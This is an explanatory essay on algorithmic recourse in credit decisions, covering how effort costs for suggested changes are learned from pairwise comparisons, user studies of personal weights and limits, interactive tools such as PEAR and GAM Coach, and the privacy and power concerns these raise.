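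Suppose that two thirds of people also find the raise easier than a degree. Those odds are 2 to 1, which gives a difference in strength of ln 2, or 0.69. The differences add up, so the model predicts that 89% of people (odds of 8 to 1) would find the wait easier than the degree, although nobody has compared those two. The lender can check this by asking people to compare them. If only 70% chose the wait, no set of strengths would fit all three answers.

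The more people agree on which of two changes is easier, the further apart in effort the model places them. This works if all pairs are about equally hard to judge, but some are much easier than others. If 100 people were asked whether it is easier to wait six months or seven, perhaps 99 would say six. The strengths would then differ by ln 99, about 4.6, which is more than three times the gap between the wait and the raise, although the two waits are only a month apart.

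The 80% can also arise in a group where everyone is unsure and each person would choose the wait four times out of five. Or 80 people with steady jobs may be certain they would choose the wait, while the other 20, whose contracts are about to end, are just as certain they would not. The strengths are the same in both cases, so the lender could not tell from them that, in the second case, advice to wait is useless to 20 people.

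### Turning strengths into costs

The formula depends only on the difference between two strengths, so strengths of 1.39 and 0 predict the same 80% as 11.39 and 10, or 0.69 and −0.69. A program therefore needs a convention to settle on one set of values. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires all the strengths to add up to zero. The convention doesn't affect the ranking of single changes, but it does affect the total cost of several changes.

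Suppose people prefer a $2,500 raise to a degree by 6 to 1, and a three-month wait to a degree by 12 to 1. If the degree's strength is set to 0, the raise has a strength of 1.79 and the wait 2.48. The invented applicant can get the loan with either the degree alone or the raise and the wait together. A change with lower strength should have a higher cost, as it does in every row of the table.

| Cost | $2,500 raise | Three-month wait | Raise and wait | Degree |
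|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − β | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.72 | 3 |
| 5 − β | 3.21 | 2.52 | 5.72 | 5 |
| e^(−β) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the middle row, the lowest-effort advice is to spend years on a degree. All three rows are consistent with every answer people gave, so the choice between them has to be based on something other than those answers.

If the strengths β add up to zero, some of them are positive, and using −β as the weight makes those weights negative. A program that multiplies the size of a change by its weight could then count a longer wait as less effort than a shorter one. Adding a large enough constant makes all the weights positive, but the size of the constant again affects the advice.

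### From expert panels to whole plans

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) used the model to obtain costs for AReS, a program that summarises recourse for a whole population. AReS produces a short set of if-then rules. Before putting a lending model into use, a lender can see from these rules what refused people in each group would have to change. To keep the changes easy, AReS needs a cost for every feature. Rawal and Lakkaraju thought that even experts would struggle to name precise costs but could easily compare two features, knowing, for example, that increasing income is much harder for a customer than opening more bank accounts. When experts disagree, the share of votes becomes the probability in the formula.

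In this version a higher strength means a harder change, so the strength serves as the cost. The program adds up the costs of the features that a rule changes and, separately, the sizes of the changes, because $5,000 more income is easier to get than $50,000 more. Moving up one income band has size 1, as does any change of category.

Since the program adds these totals, each further step raises the cost by the same amount for every feature. Suppose that income has a cost of 3, bank accounts have a cost of 1, and both totals carry the same weight. Moving up five bands then costs 3 + 5 = 8 for income and 1 + 5 = 6 for bank accounts. Income is three times as hard to change, but the program counts that difficulty only once, however far income has to rise.

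In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju learned the feature costs from a random probability drawn for each pair of features, not from experts' comparisons. With random probabilities, any three features have a one in four chance of forming a circle, in which the first is usually harder to change than the second, the second harder than the third, and the third harder than the first. No set of feature strengths can reproduce such a circle. AReS had the lowest average feature cost in all nine combinations of model and data set, but since the costs were random, this shows only that AReS is good at minimising whatever costs it receives.

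Participants in the evaluation judged the summaries, not the costs. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others. Nine of the ten participants who saw AReS rules noticed a bias, compared with two of the ten who saw averages of individual recommendations.

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) used the Bradley-Terry model in the same way, to set costs for four actions in a home-equity credit data set. It also used made-up comparisons, and suggested that a lender could get real ones by asking several experts.

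In *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024) ask the person who needs the loan which changes are easier. A higher strength β now means an easier change, so the cost is −β. People compare whole plans, each of which may change several features, because some questions about single features are absurd, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change.

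To compare two plans, the program pairs every change in one with every change in the other and averages the probabilities. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's example, a 28-year-old city resident with an income of $2,000 is refused a $12,000 loan. They could borrow $10,000 and wait until they are 31, or move to the suburbs and raise their income to $3,000. Suppose e^β is 10 for the loan amount, 3 for the address, 2 for income and 1 for age.

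| Comparison | Probability that the first is easier |
|---|---|
| Loan amount and address | 0.77 |
| Loan amount and income | 0.83 |
| Age and address | 0.25 |
| Age and income | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.55 |

Borrowing less and waiting is therefore slightly easier than moving and earning more. If e^β is 10, 9, 8 and 1, the features stay in the same order of difficulty, but the average falls to 0.32 and moving and earning more becomes the easier plan. Rawal and Lakkaraju use this example to prove that a program can't choose between plans from a ranking of the features alone and needs numbers for their difficulty.

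But averaging can make a plan look easier when a second task is added to it, which breaks Ustun and colleagues' rule that a larger change should never cost less. Suppose that e^β is 4 for the wait and 1 for both the raise and the degree. The raise alone ties with the degree, at 0.5, but the raise and the wait together beat it, at (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. Adding up the costs would avoid this if every cost were positive, but −β often isn't. All the costs in Rawal and Lakkaraju's example are zero or negative.

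The program learns from plans by reversing the procedure. If someone prefers one plan with two changes to another with two changes, the program splits the choice into four votes, each worth a quarter, between a feature in one plan and a feature in the other. Someone who chose a plan because it involved borrowing less would also cast a quarter of a vote for its other change, ageing three years, over moving house. Such errors should partly cancel out if each feature appears alongside many others.

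Rawal and Lakkaraju tested the method on simulated answers. They drew the strengths of 5 to 20 features at random, generated comparisons from them and tried to recover the strengths. More comparisons gave smaller errors. Comparing whole plans of up to six changes also worked, although nobody has proved that it must. The test was easy. The strengths all lay between 0 and 1, so the simulated people could split no more sharply than 73 to 27, even between the easiest and the hardest feature. Real people would probably agree far more that getting a degree is harder than a short wait. And because the simulated answers followed the same formula that the program was fitting, the test couldn't show whether real people choose this way.

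### The wrong weights for everyone

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tried the method on real people. They made up 100,000 loan applications with five features: income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts applications by a series of simple questions, to predict their invented bank's decisions, and it reached 99.15% accuracy. For each refusal, they found up to 15 plans by looking for nearby branches of the tree that led to approval. They threw out implausible plans, such as those that lowered income or credit score.

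They compared two measures of a plan. The plain distance is the l_1 distance with each change divided by the range of its feature. The weighted distance also multiplies each change by an effort weight:

weighted distance = w_1 × |d_1| / R_1 + … + w_n × |d_n| / R_n

For a pilot study, the researchers recruited 20 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $3 each. Each participant saw 20 refused applications and chose the more acceptable of two plans for each. The researchers set the effort weights themselves and used the same ones for everyone.

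The researchers included a pair of plans only if one had the smaller plain distance and the other had the smaller weighted distance. Participants chose the plan with the smaller plain distance in 63.81% of cases and the plan with the smaller weighted distance in 36.29%. (These figures add up to 100.10%, so at least one must be slightly off.) The researchers also found that participants chose the sparser plan about 69% of the time.

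Choudhury and colleagues conclude from the 63.81% that plain distance does not capture people's preferences well enough. That may be true, but the same answers are much stronger evidence against the weights. The researchers had thought about which changes were hard, yet a formula that ignored difficulty predicted people's choices better than their weights did. A lender that replaces distance with its own staff's idea of effort could easily give worse advice than before.

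The participants' comments show what went wrong. Contrary to what the weights implied, one participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. Participants also ranked the five features in very different orders, so no single set of weights could have suited them all.

### Each person's own weights

For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues recruited 43 adults in the United States through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Forty-one completed both one-hour video interviews and received a $30 gift card.

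In the first interview, each person imagined being refused credit in 25 scenarios and chose between two plans in each. The researchers then fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to get five weights for that person. In the second interview, the participants saw 15 new pairs of plans. One plan in each pair had the smaller plain distance, and the other had the smaller distance under that person's weights.

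In 80.2% of cases, people chose the plan that their own weights favoured. Fourteen of the 41 did so in more than 90% of cases, and 31 did so in at least 70%. Only two people went against their weights more often than not. In the first interview, most people had chosen the plan favoured by a single set of weights for everyone in only 40% to 60% of cases, even though the researchers had based that set on the pilot.

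This is the best evidence so far that effort weights are worth learning, because answers from one interview predicted choices in another. Twenty-five answers were enough to learn weights for five features. A real lender's file may have 20 or more features, which would require a longer interview or cruder weights.

The 80.2% covers only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, because the researchers again picked those pairs, so it does not mean that plain distance gets four out of five choices wrong in general. Suppose that a lender's program also compares pairs on which the measures agree, and that people choose the plan both measures favour 90% of the time. Plain distance would then match people's choices on 90% of those pairs.

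| Pairs on which the measures agree | Choices predicted by own weights | Choices predicted by plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 87 | 69 |
| 90 of 100 | 89 | 83 |

Personal weights are better in both rows, but their advantage depends on how often the measures disagree and would be much smaller than a comparison of 80% with 20% suggests. The selection also explains how plain distance could score higher than the alternatives in the pilot and so much lower here, since its score in each study depended on the alternatives it was compared with.

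Rawal and Lakkaraju's procedure records which features a plan changes but not by how much, so the trade-off between features still depends partly on the data set, as it did with the personal weights at the two lenders. The procedure treats someone who would rather earn $500 more than raise their credit score by 100 points the same as someone who would rather earn $5,000 more than raise it by 10. All the choices in this study came from one data set, so the problem could not show up.

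### How far people will go

Some participants in the pilot had picked a plan only because the other one required something they considered out of reach. Choudhury and colleagues suspected that people have a limit for each feature, and searched for these limits in the second interview with another ten pairs.

Suppose a participant preferred raising their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing $9,000 instead of $10,000. The interviewer then raised the income target in $500 steps, without changing the loan plan, until the participant switched to the smaller loan or rejected both plans. If they switched, the interviewer began reducing the loan in the same way. A participant who accepted an income target of $8,000 but not $8,500 had an income limit between the two.

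Choudhury and colleagues report that everyone had a limit for every feature. One person would not attempt a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. Another thought that raising their income by more than 20% would mean finding a new job. No effort weight can represent this second limit, because the effort jumps at the point where the current employer would refuse a larger raise.

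However, the procedure mixes limits with preferences. Someone who rejects both plans shows that each has passed a limit, but someone who switches from the raise to the smaller loan may only find the raise the worse of two acceptable plans. A weighted distance predicts that switch without any limits. The interviewers asked people for their reasons to check, so the limits are probably real, but some of the figures may be too low. The switching point is also useful in itself, because it gives a lender the exchange rate between income and loan size in dollars, without using the range of either feature. For example, someone who switches at about $8,000 finds $3,000 more a month roughly as hard as borrowing $1,000 less.

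The researchers also tested whether people prefer round figures. They expected a target of $5,500 to be more attractive than one of $5,257.29, even though it requires a larger change. Ten pairs in the second interview differed only in this way, and participants split almost evenly, 50.64% for the rounded plan and 49.26% for the exact one.

Choudhury and colleagues take this as strong evidence against their hypothesis. The result is also hard to reconcile with weighted distance, which predicts that people will nearly always choose the smaller change. Participants said they chose based on how easy a change was or on its long-term benefits, such as a better credit score. One preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". For at least some people, then, a higher target was a reason to choose a plan. Barocas and colleagues noted that people welcome extra income whether or not they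 get the loan.

### A two-stage model and 32 choices

From these findings, Choudhury and colleagues built a model of how people choose, called Acceptability and Weighted Proximity:

1. The person rejects any plan that goes beyond their limit for some feature.
2. Among the plans that are left, the person picks the one with the smallest distance under their own weights.

The researchers report that the model predicts people's choices with 84.37% accuracy, which they describe as 34% better than plain distance. Of the 369 scenarios in the second interview, 337 had at most one plan within the person's limits, so the second stage had nothing to predict. The accuracy comes from the other 32, of which the model predicted 27 correctly.

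With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. This range includes the 80.2% that the weights achieved without limits, so the study doesn't show that the first stage improves predictions. The 34% seems to come from dividing 84.37% by the pilot's 63%, which compares different people choosing between different pairs of plans. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model on the data they built it from and that it needs a test on new data. They also note that they studied only credit, with a simple artificial data set and a small American sample.

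The first stage may still be the more useful of the two. A person can state limits before the search begins, so the limits do not have to come from a statistical model. An applicant who tells the invented lender "no more than $2,000 extra, and no longer than eight months" rules out the $5,000 raise and the degree, leaving the six-month wait. Such limits can also rule out every option, as Budde and colleagues found in their simulation.

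### Language models as judges of effort

In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) asked which popular cost function best measures effort. They argued that nobody had seriously compared these functions, either by computation or against human judgment. They proposed four metrics that check whether a function meets the minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. They also extended existing methods by replacing human judges with large language models and instructing the models on what a good cost should be like.

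Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when language models supplied the extra comparisons. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues therefore recommend this combination in practice.

Estimating these weights reliably takes many comparisons. If only 10 people compare the wait with the raise and 8 choose the wait, the estimated difference in strength is again 1.39, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0 to 2.8. With 100 people, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.9. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Twenty features make 190 pairs. To weight a second $5,000 differently from the first, a program needs comparisons for different amounts of change, and with five amounts per feature there are 100 possible changes and 4,950 pairs. At the pace of Choudhury and colleagues' first interview, one person would need almost 200 hours to compare them all. The Bradley-Terry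 model can estimate many of the pairs from the others, but it does so well only if people's answers follow its formula.

A language model can compare all 4,950 pairs in an afternoon. How good its answers are depends on what they are meant to represent. A function can meet minimal requirements, such as Ustun and colleagues' rule that making no change requires no effort, and still be badly wrong about how hard it is to get a raise. If the instructions to the language models resembled the requirements that the metrics check, good scores would partly reflect how well the models had followed their instructions.

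### Ratings that follow distance

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, made a more direct check by giving 14 language models the same tasks as people in five published user studies and comparing the results. One of these studies was the car loan study by Tominaga and colleagues. The original materials were not available, so they built 200 plans for 39 refused applicants from German credit data. Each model rated, from 1 to 7, how willing it would be to carry out each plan.

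All 14 models tended to give lower ratings to plans with a larger l_1 distance. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley measured this tendency with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a plan that is farther away always gets a lower rating and 0 if there is no such tendency. It ranged from 0.15 for OpenAI's o4-mini to 0.76 for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The average was 0.51, the lowest of the five studies.

They count a higher correlation as better agreement with people because the Japanese participants had also been less willing to act on distant plans. But the correlation compares a language model's ratings with l_1 distance, not with people's answers. A program that ignored effort and rated plans only by distance would score 1. In the original study, people's willingness fell with distance at first but soon levelled off, so a model that imitated them closely would score well below 1. The test therefore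 shows that language models tend to favor smaller changes, but not that they can identify which of two equally distant changes is harder.

The results vary, so a lender's choice of language model for setting effort weights could alter the advice, much as the choice of scale does. The choice is difficult because a model's performance in one task is a poor guide to its performance in another. GPT-5 mini agreed best with people across the five studies but reached only 0.50 on the loan plans. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best on the loan plans, but in a study about improving a medical prediction model, it tended to rank explanations higher when people had done worse with them (a correlation of −0.50).

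### Whose effort the answers describe

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley argue that a language model's ranking could be right even if its ratings are not. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. Likewise, the model ranks two items in the same order as people do if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between people's average ratings.

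Suppose people rate the difficulty of the $5,000 raise at 5 out of 7 and the wait at 4, on average. A language model that underrates both by 1.5 gives 3.5 and 2.5, which is still the right order. One that underrates the raise by 1.5 and the wait by 0.2 gives 3.5 and 3.8, which reverses the order. When people's averages are further apart, the model's two errors can differ by more before the order changes.

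This supports using language models for comparisons in which one change is much harder than the other. A model would surely rank a degree as harder than a six-month wait, which l_p distance cannot be relied on to do. The argument is much weaker for comparing the raise with the wait, where people's averages may be close, and close comparisons are the ones in which an applicant needs advice. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley found that rankings are most reliable when the items differ in kind and people's reactions to them differ a lot.

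Asking a language model more times makes its estimate of effort more stable, but doesn't bring it closer to anyone's real effort. With 100 answers per model, an estimated 93.4% of the comparisons come out the same way as in the full set of that model's answers, and with 300 answers, 96.7% do.

People disagree about the raise and the wait because they have different jobs, savings and families, whereas a language model's repeated answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. If 80 of the language model's 100 answers favour the wait, the Bradley-Terry model returns the same 1.39 as it would for 100 people, but the other 20 answers do not come from people with expiring contracts. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley say that repeated sampling does not show that a model has reproduced the differences between people. In Choudhury and colleagues' study those differences were the main finding,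 and weights shared by everyone predicted people's choices hardly better than a coin toss.

A lender could describe the applicant's circumstances to the language model and ask it to estimate how much effort a change would take that person. The description would have to include details missing from the loan file, such as when the contract ends. The lender would have to ask the applicant for these, and could just as well ask which change is easier.

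More modestly, a language model could supply the starting weights, and the applicant's own answers could then correct them. The applicant would need to answer fewer than 25 questions if the starting weights were good, and poor ones would do limited harm as long as the applicant's answers could override them. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley similarly suggest that researchers use language models to narrow down a list of methods before people test them, but they do not expect the models to replace user studies.

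## Finding out what a change costs one person

A lender can't learn from a loan file how hard a change would be for the applicant. Suppose two people have the same file as the invented applicant, with an income of $30,000, one year in the job, no degree and an old default. One, the parent, looks after a small child alone and works fixed hours in a secure job near the nursery. The other, the mover, has free evenings, no ties and a contract that may not be renewed, and could get a job in another city at $45,000. Taking it would reset the mover's time in the job to zero, but $45,000 is just enough to qualify for a loan from the first day.

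The table gives their costs on a scale from 0 (no effort) to 1 (as hard as a change can be).

| | Wait six months | Extra hours for $5,000 more | New job at $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mover | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A lender that sees only the two applicants' identical files has to give both the same advice. Working extra hours has the lowest average cost, but it is neither applicant's best option.

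### A short list for a stranger

Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, get around this without asking the person anything. Their program imagines M people with different costs and looks for a short list of plans, S, in which most of them would find a cheap one. It minimises the expected minimum cost:

EMC(S) = (1/M) × (lowest cost in S for person 1 + … + lowest cost in S for person M)

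If the imagined people are the parent and the mover, the best list of two plans is the wait and the new job, with an expected minimum cost of 0.1. That cost is 0.2 for the wait and the extra hours, and 0.35 for the extra hours and the new job. The best list of two therefore leaves out the extra hours, the best single plan.

The program makes up each imagined person in four steps:

1. It picks at random which features the person could change. Changing any other feature has an infinite cost.
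2. It divides a preference score of 1 among those features at random.
3. It measures each change by its percentile shift and by the share of the available steps it takes (a master's degree is two steps up from a high school diploma), and mixes the two measures in a random proportion.
4. It multiplies the result by 1 minus the feature's preference score and adds a little noise.

The last step gives the wrong costs for people with few options. When someone can change only one feature, that feature gets the whole preference score, so the program multiplies the cost of every change to it by 0. If the parent could only wait, the program would count a ten-year wait as no harder than a six-month one.

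These costs are also assigned to features, and a larger rise never costs less than a smaller one. Every imagined person would therefore find earning $5,000 more in the same job at least as easy as earning $15,000 more in a new one, so the mover's best plan would never be on the list. It is there in the example only because the table treats the new job as an option with its own cost.

To build the list, the program starts with ten plans and repeatedly makes a variant of each by changing two features. It replaces an existing plan with a variant only when the swap lowers the expected minimum cost. Yadav and colleagues tested this on simulated people and counted a person as satisfied if the best plan on the list cost them less than 1 in total.

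| Method | Satisfied, census income data | Satisfied, reoffending data |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 6.3% | 30.0% |
| Ustun and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 65.8% |
| Yadav and colleagues' method | 72.6% | 82.2% |
| The same, best of several searches | 75.8% | 83.7% |

The paper's text reports the largest gain, 25.89 points, on the reoffending data, but the table of results shows it on the census data. Random search produced by far the most varied lists but satisfied few people, which suggests that variety alone won't give each person a usable plan. Lists of three plans satisfied most of the people whom longer lists satisfied.

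A cost of 1 is the hardest possible change to a single feature, so a "satisfied" person may still face a lot of work. On the reoffending data, the share of satisfied people equals the share who got a plan they could carry out. The gains therefore come largely from avoiding features people can't change, and less from finding easy changes among the features they can.

The simulated people also came from the same random procedure as the imagined ones. When Yadav and colleagues used only percentile shifts for one group and only steps for the other, the results hardly changed, but both groups still had costs of the same general form. In the one test with humans, three research assistants played 100 of the simulated people, using preference scores that the program had generated. They preferred the new method's advice in 57% of cases and that of Ustun and colleagues' method in 25%. One simulated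 24-year-old, for example, most preferred to change his capital losses, and the lowest-cost advice for him was to raise them from 0 to 1.

### One round of questions

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* proposes PEAR, a program that uses a person's choices to estimate what each change costs them. It assigns a probability to each possible set of costs and shows the person two to four plans, each of which would get them the loan. The person picks one, and the program updates the probabilities and offers another choice.

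PEAR chooses the set of plans that minimises the expected cost of the plan the person picks. If people always pick their lowest-cost plan, Yadav and colleagues minimise the same quantity. A set that includes a low-cost plan for each kind of person also makes a good question, because the person's choice shows which kind they are.

Suppose that PEAR considers the parent and the mover equally likely. Checking every possible set of plans would take too long in a real case, so it builds the question one plan at a time. It starts with the plan that has the lowest expected cost, the extra hours, and adds the one that improves the set most, the wait. The question is then whether the applicant would rather work extra hours or wait six months. (Asking about the wait and the new job would be better, at 0.1 against 0.2, but the shortcut misses it.)

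People sometimes answer carelessly, so PEAR assumes that the chance of picking a plan is proportional to e^(−λ × cost), where a larger λ means more reliable answers. With λ = 5, the parent picks the wait 92% of the time and the mover 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Answer | Probability of parent | Probability of mover | Plan with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 95% | 5% | wait (0.14) |
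| Extra hours | 7% | 93% | new job (0.17) |

One answer is enough to give each person their best plan, even the mover, whose plan the question didn't mention. The risk is that someone with free evenings who can't leave town because of a sick relative would also choose the extra hours, and PEAR would recommend moving. A second question could correct this, but only if the program had allowed for such a person from the start.

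The actual program uses a continuous range of costs, with one weight per feature and extra weights for links between features. For the next question, it assumes that the person has taken the first step of the chosen plan, because one change can affect how hard the next one is. The motivating example is a degree that makes a better-paid job easier to get. In the printed formula, a link adds its weight times the current value of the linked feature to the cost. A degree therefore makes the job easier only if the weight is negative, and a large enough value could then push the cost below zero.

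In simulations on census and credit data, ten questions closed 55% to 91% of the gap between the plan for an average person and the plan PEAR would have produced from the person's actual costs. The result depended on the data, the number of options per question and the reliability of the answers. On the credit data, PEAR found a working plan for 89% of simulated people, at an average cost of about 100. FARE, the older program that PEAR builds on, uses no questions and found a working plan for 86%, at an average cost of 162.

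Nobody tested PEAR on real borrowers. According to the paper, this is because a realistic test is difficult to run, since it needs people who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in something that matters to them.

### Sliders, ranges and rankings

An applicant can also state their terms directly. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a web page that shows a refused applicant five plans and lets them adjust the search by setting an acceptable range for each feature, a maximum number of changes and how difficult each feature is to change. The program works with generalised additive models, which look up points for each feature value, and sometimes for pairs of features, and add them up. It multiplies the distance for a feature by 0.1 if the person rates it very easy to change, 0.5 for easy, 2 for hard and 10 for very hard, and leaves the feature out of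 its plans if they rate it impossible.

At lender 2, whose customer data favoured the raise, the parent could mark income as very hard to change. This would increase the raise's distance from 0.33 to 3.3, so the program would recommend the wait, at 0.5. The mover does worse. If the mover marks time in the job as impossible to extend and income as very easy to change, the program recommends earning $5,000 more, because it assumes that time in the job stays at one year. But a new job at $35,000 would lower the mover's score to 6.

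The page also has a slider that shows how the score changes with any value the person tries, so the mover could set time in the job to 0 and raise income until the bar reached the threshold, at $45,000.

Wang and colleagues tried the page on 41 online workers in the United States, who pretended to be refused applicants and looked for a plan they liked. The typical participant went through three rounds, or about 15 plans. Finding a satisfactory plan took under nine minutes on average. Of the 41, 33 chose a plan that reflected their settings and eight chose one of the first five. This result probably overstates the value of the settings, because participants had just watched a tutorial on using them and no control group saw 15 plans without settings.

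The settings are better evidence. Among the chosen plans, six came from people who had marked the loan amount as very easy to change and nine from people who had marked it as impossible to change. No single cost function could fit both groups. This is consistent with the work of Choudhury and colleagues, who used interviews to learn a separate set of effort weights for each person.

Participants also used the sliders a lot, although this didn't change the plans. Thirty-two of them tried out values for 99 features in total, 60 of which weren't in the plan on the screen. Seven participants came across advice that made no sense, such as borrowing $13 more to get approved.

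Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, instead ask people how to divide the total cost among features. In their example, Alice wants 80% of the cost to come from a shorter loan and 20% from a smaller one. She also sets limits and ranks the yes/no changes, such as finding a guarantor. In their survey of 40 people, 60% would rather state preferences for each feature than choose from ready-made options or receive a single plan.

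However, setting shares can require extra work from the person. Suppose the parent asks for 80% of the cost to come from time in the job and 20% from income. With the log-percentile costs from the earlier example (0.08 for six months and 0.18 for $5,000), meeting these shares would take about 5.4 more months and $500 more income. The parent would have to ask for a small raise to save less than three weeks.

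The printed method can also reverse a person's preferences. It uses the log-percentile cost from Ustun and colleagues with the fraction still upside down, so the cost of any upward move is negative. The program favours the feature with the largest ratio of preference to cost. Suppose raising income and extending time in the job each cost −0.1, and the person's preferences for them are 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are then −8 and −2, so the program favours extending time in the job, which the person likes less.

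*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared guided questions in the style of PEAR with free exploration in the style of GAM Coach. Twelve students used both to get a loan for a fictional character. Their ratings did not differ significantly, but 12 people are too few to conclude much from that. Several commented that the guided version was quicker and the exploratory one more exciting, and one said the exploratory version took too long and was confusing. Because the students were acting for a fictional character, the study couldn't show whether either version leads to advice that suits the user's own life.

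### Who loses options

In the simulation by Budde and colleagues, an exact search found no working advice for most people who could change only one of the four features, because it had to produce realistic profiles. Their own faster program, iCARMA, a neural network trained to advise everyone, still found working advice for 83.6% of people under the same limit. But few real people match the profiles it recommended. Only 25.8% of them were at least as likely in the data as the person's current profile, compared with 88.6% when people could change all four features.

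On real credit records, random limits reduced the share of people with working advice from 88% to 75%, and the average cost also fell, from 0.58 to 0.55. The average covers only advice that worked, so it can fall when it no longer includes people with difficult cases.

Rankings interfere with the search less than limits do. When simulated people only ranked the features, the exact search found advice for as many of them as it did without any preferences. The share advised to change the feature they least wanted to change fell from 61% under the plain cost to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the cost rose with rank. For iCARMA the share fell from 85% to about 4%, but its profiles became less realistic.

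To see who bears the burden of limits on which features people can change, Budde and colleagues added an invented race attribute to their simulated loan data, assigned at random so that it had no effect on income or any other feature. Each person could change only two features, mostly income and savings in one group and mostly the amount and length of the loan in the other. When white people were far more likely to be in the income and savings group, non-white people got higher-cost and less realistic advice. Women already faced higher costs than men, and the limits widened that gap, most of all when high earners were the ones who could change their finances, and non-white women did worst.

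Budde and colleagues chose these patterns, so the simulation doesn't measure inequality among real borrowers. It does show that an audit can miss inequality entirely if it assumes everyone can change the same features. If most parents at a lender can't work extra hours, an audit that treats extra hours as possible for everyone will report equal costs for parents and others with similar files.

### The autonomy paradox

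Barocas and colleagues call it a paradox that advice meant to respect a person's autonomy can require intruding on that person's life. To send the parent and the mover different plans, the lender has to learn about the child and the contract, or about preferences that would let it guess them. If an applicant rejects every plan with longer hours or a move, the lender has a good clue that someone at home needs care. The paper on PEAR acknowledges that PEAR's questions may touch on sensitive matters, and Budde and colleagues have privacy concerns about long question sessions.

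One way to reduce the intrusion is to ask people for their limits but not their reasons. Budde and colleagues suggest asking once, before the program recommends anything, which features a person can't change and how they rank or score the others. The parent can then rule out more income without explaining why, although the lender may still guess the reason. Yadav and colleagues' method avoids the intrusion altogether, but some people won't find a suitable plan on the list.

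A better reply is to keep the answers from the lender. GAM Coach runs entirely in the person's web browser, so the parent could adjust the settings without the bank seeing them. The exception is the receipt, a file with the person's data and saved plans that the bank signs digitally to prove it promised to lend on those terms. Anyone with the bank's signing key could forge receipts, so a real bank would have to sign them on its own computers and would then see the saved plans.

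### Who chooses the options

Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power a lender gains by choosing which changes to mention. Asking about preferences doesn't remove this power, because the lender still decides which plans the person can compare. Suppose a lender prefers customers who don't move and leaves the new job off the list. The mover would pick the extra hours, at a cost of 0.3 instead of 0.1, and would look satisfied. Applicants can't tell whether the lender has left out a plan.

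Guided questions are especially open to this because the program picks the topics. In the guided version that Esfahani and colleagues tested, people could express preferences only about features in the plan on the screen. Sliders partly fix this, since the mover can test the new job without waiting for the lender to suggest it. Receipts let a person hold the lender to a plan they have saved, but they don't reveal missing plans.

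### When people misjudge their own costs

All these methods assume that a person has a cost for each change, even if they can't put a number on it. But people may not know how hard it is to get a raise until they have asked for one. In Wang and colleagues' study, 88% of the participants who set an acceptable range changed it again straight away, as did 28% of those who set a difficulty. Wang and colleagues think that people were learning how the settings worked. This is plausible, but the logs are also consistent with people discovering what they wanted.

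PEAR allows for mistakes in people's answers, but it assumes they are random and will average out over more questions. A parent who underestimates how tiring extra hours would be will give the same wrong answer every time, and each repetition will increase PEAR's confidence in it. The parent could correct the estimate only by trying the extra hours. A lender could invite people to revise their answers after a month, and those who had judged correctly would lose nothing.

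Dishonest answers are less of a concern. Budde and colleagues argue that people gain nothing by misstating their preferences, because they would get advice that suits them less. But if a government also paid for help with the hardest changes, which Budde and colleagues suggest exploring, people would have a reason to exaggerate how hard a change is for them.

### What the answers reveal about the model

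Applicants also learn something about the lender's formula from every plan. In ten rounds with four plans each, PEAR would show a person up to 40 profiles that the lender would approve. With a linear model and l_2 distance, an applicant can work out the relative weights of all the features a plan can change from a single nearest plan, because each feature changes in proportion to its weight. Personal difficulty settings don't hide the weights, because the applicant chose those settings and can correct for them.

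Sliders reveal even more about the model. If the invented lender showed its score, the applicant could raise income by $1,000, see the score rise by 0.2, and work out the other weights in the same way. GAM Coach goes further by sending the whole model to the browser. This keeps the parent's answers private, but the lender can no longer keep its model secret.

How much a lender loses when applicants learn its formula depends on the model. Someone who learns the invented lender's formula still has to earn the money or stay in the job, whereas a formula that rewards extra accounts is easy to game. A lender could protect such a formula by limiting the number of plans and removing the sliders, but then the mover could not test the new job, and the lender would again decide which options an applicant sees.
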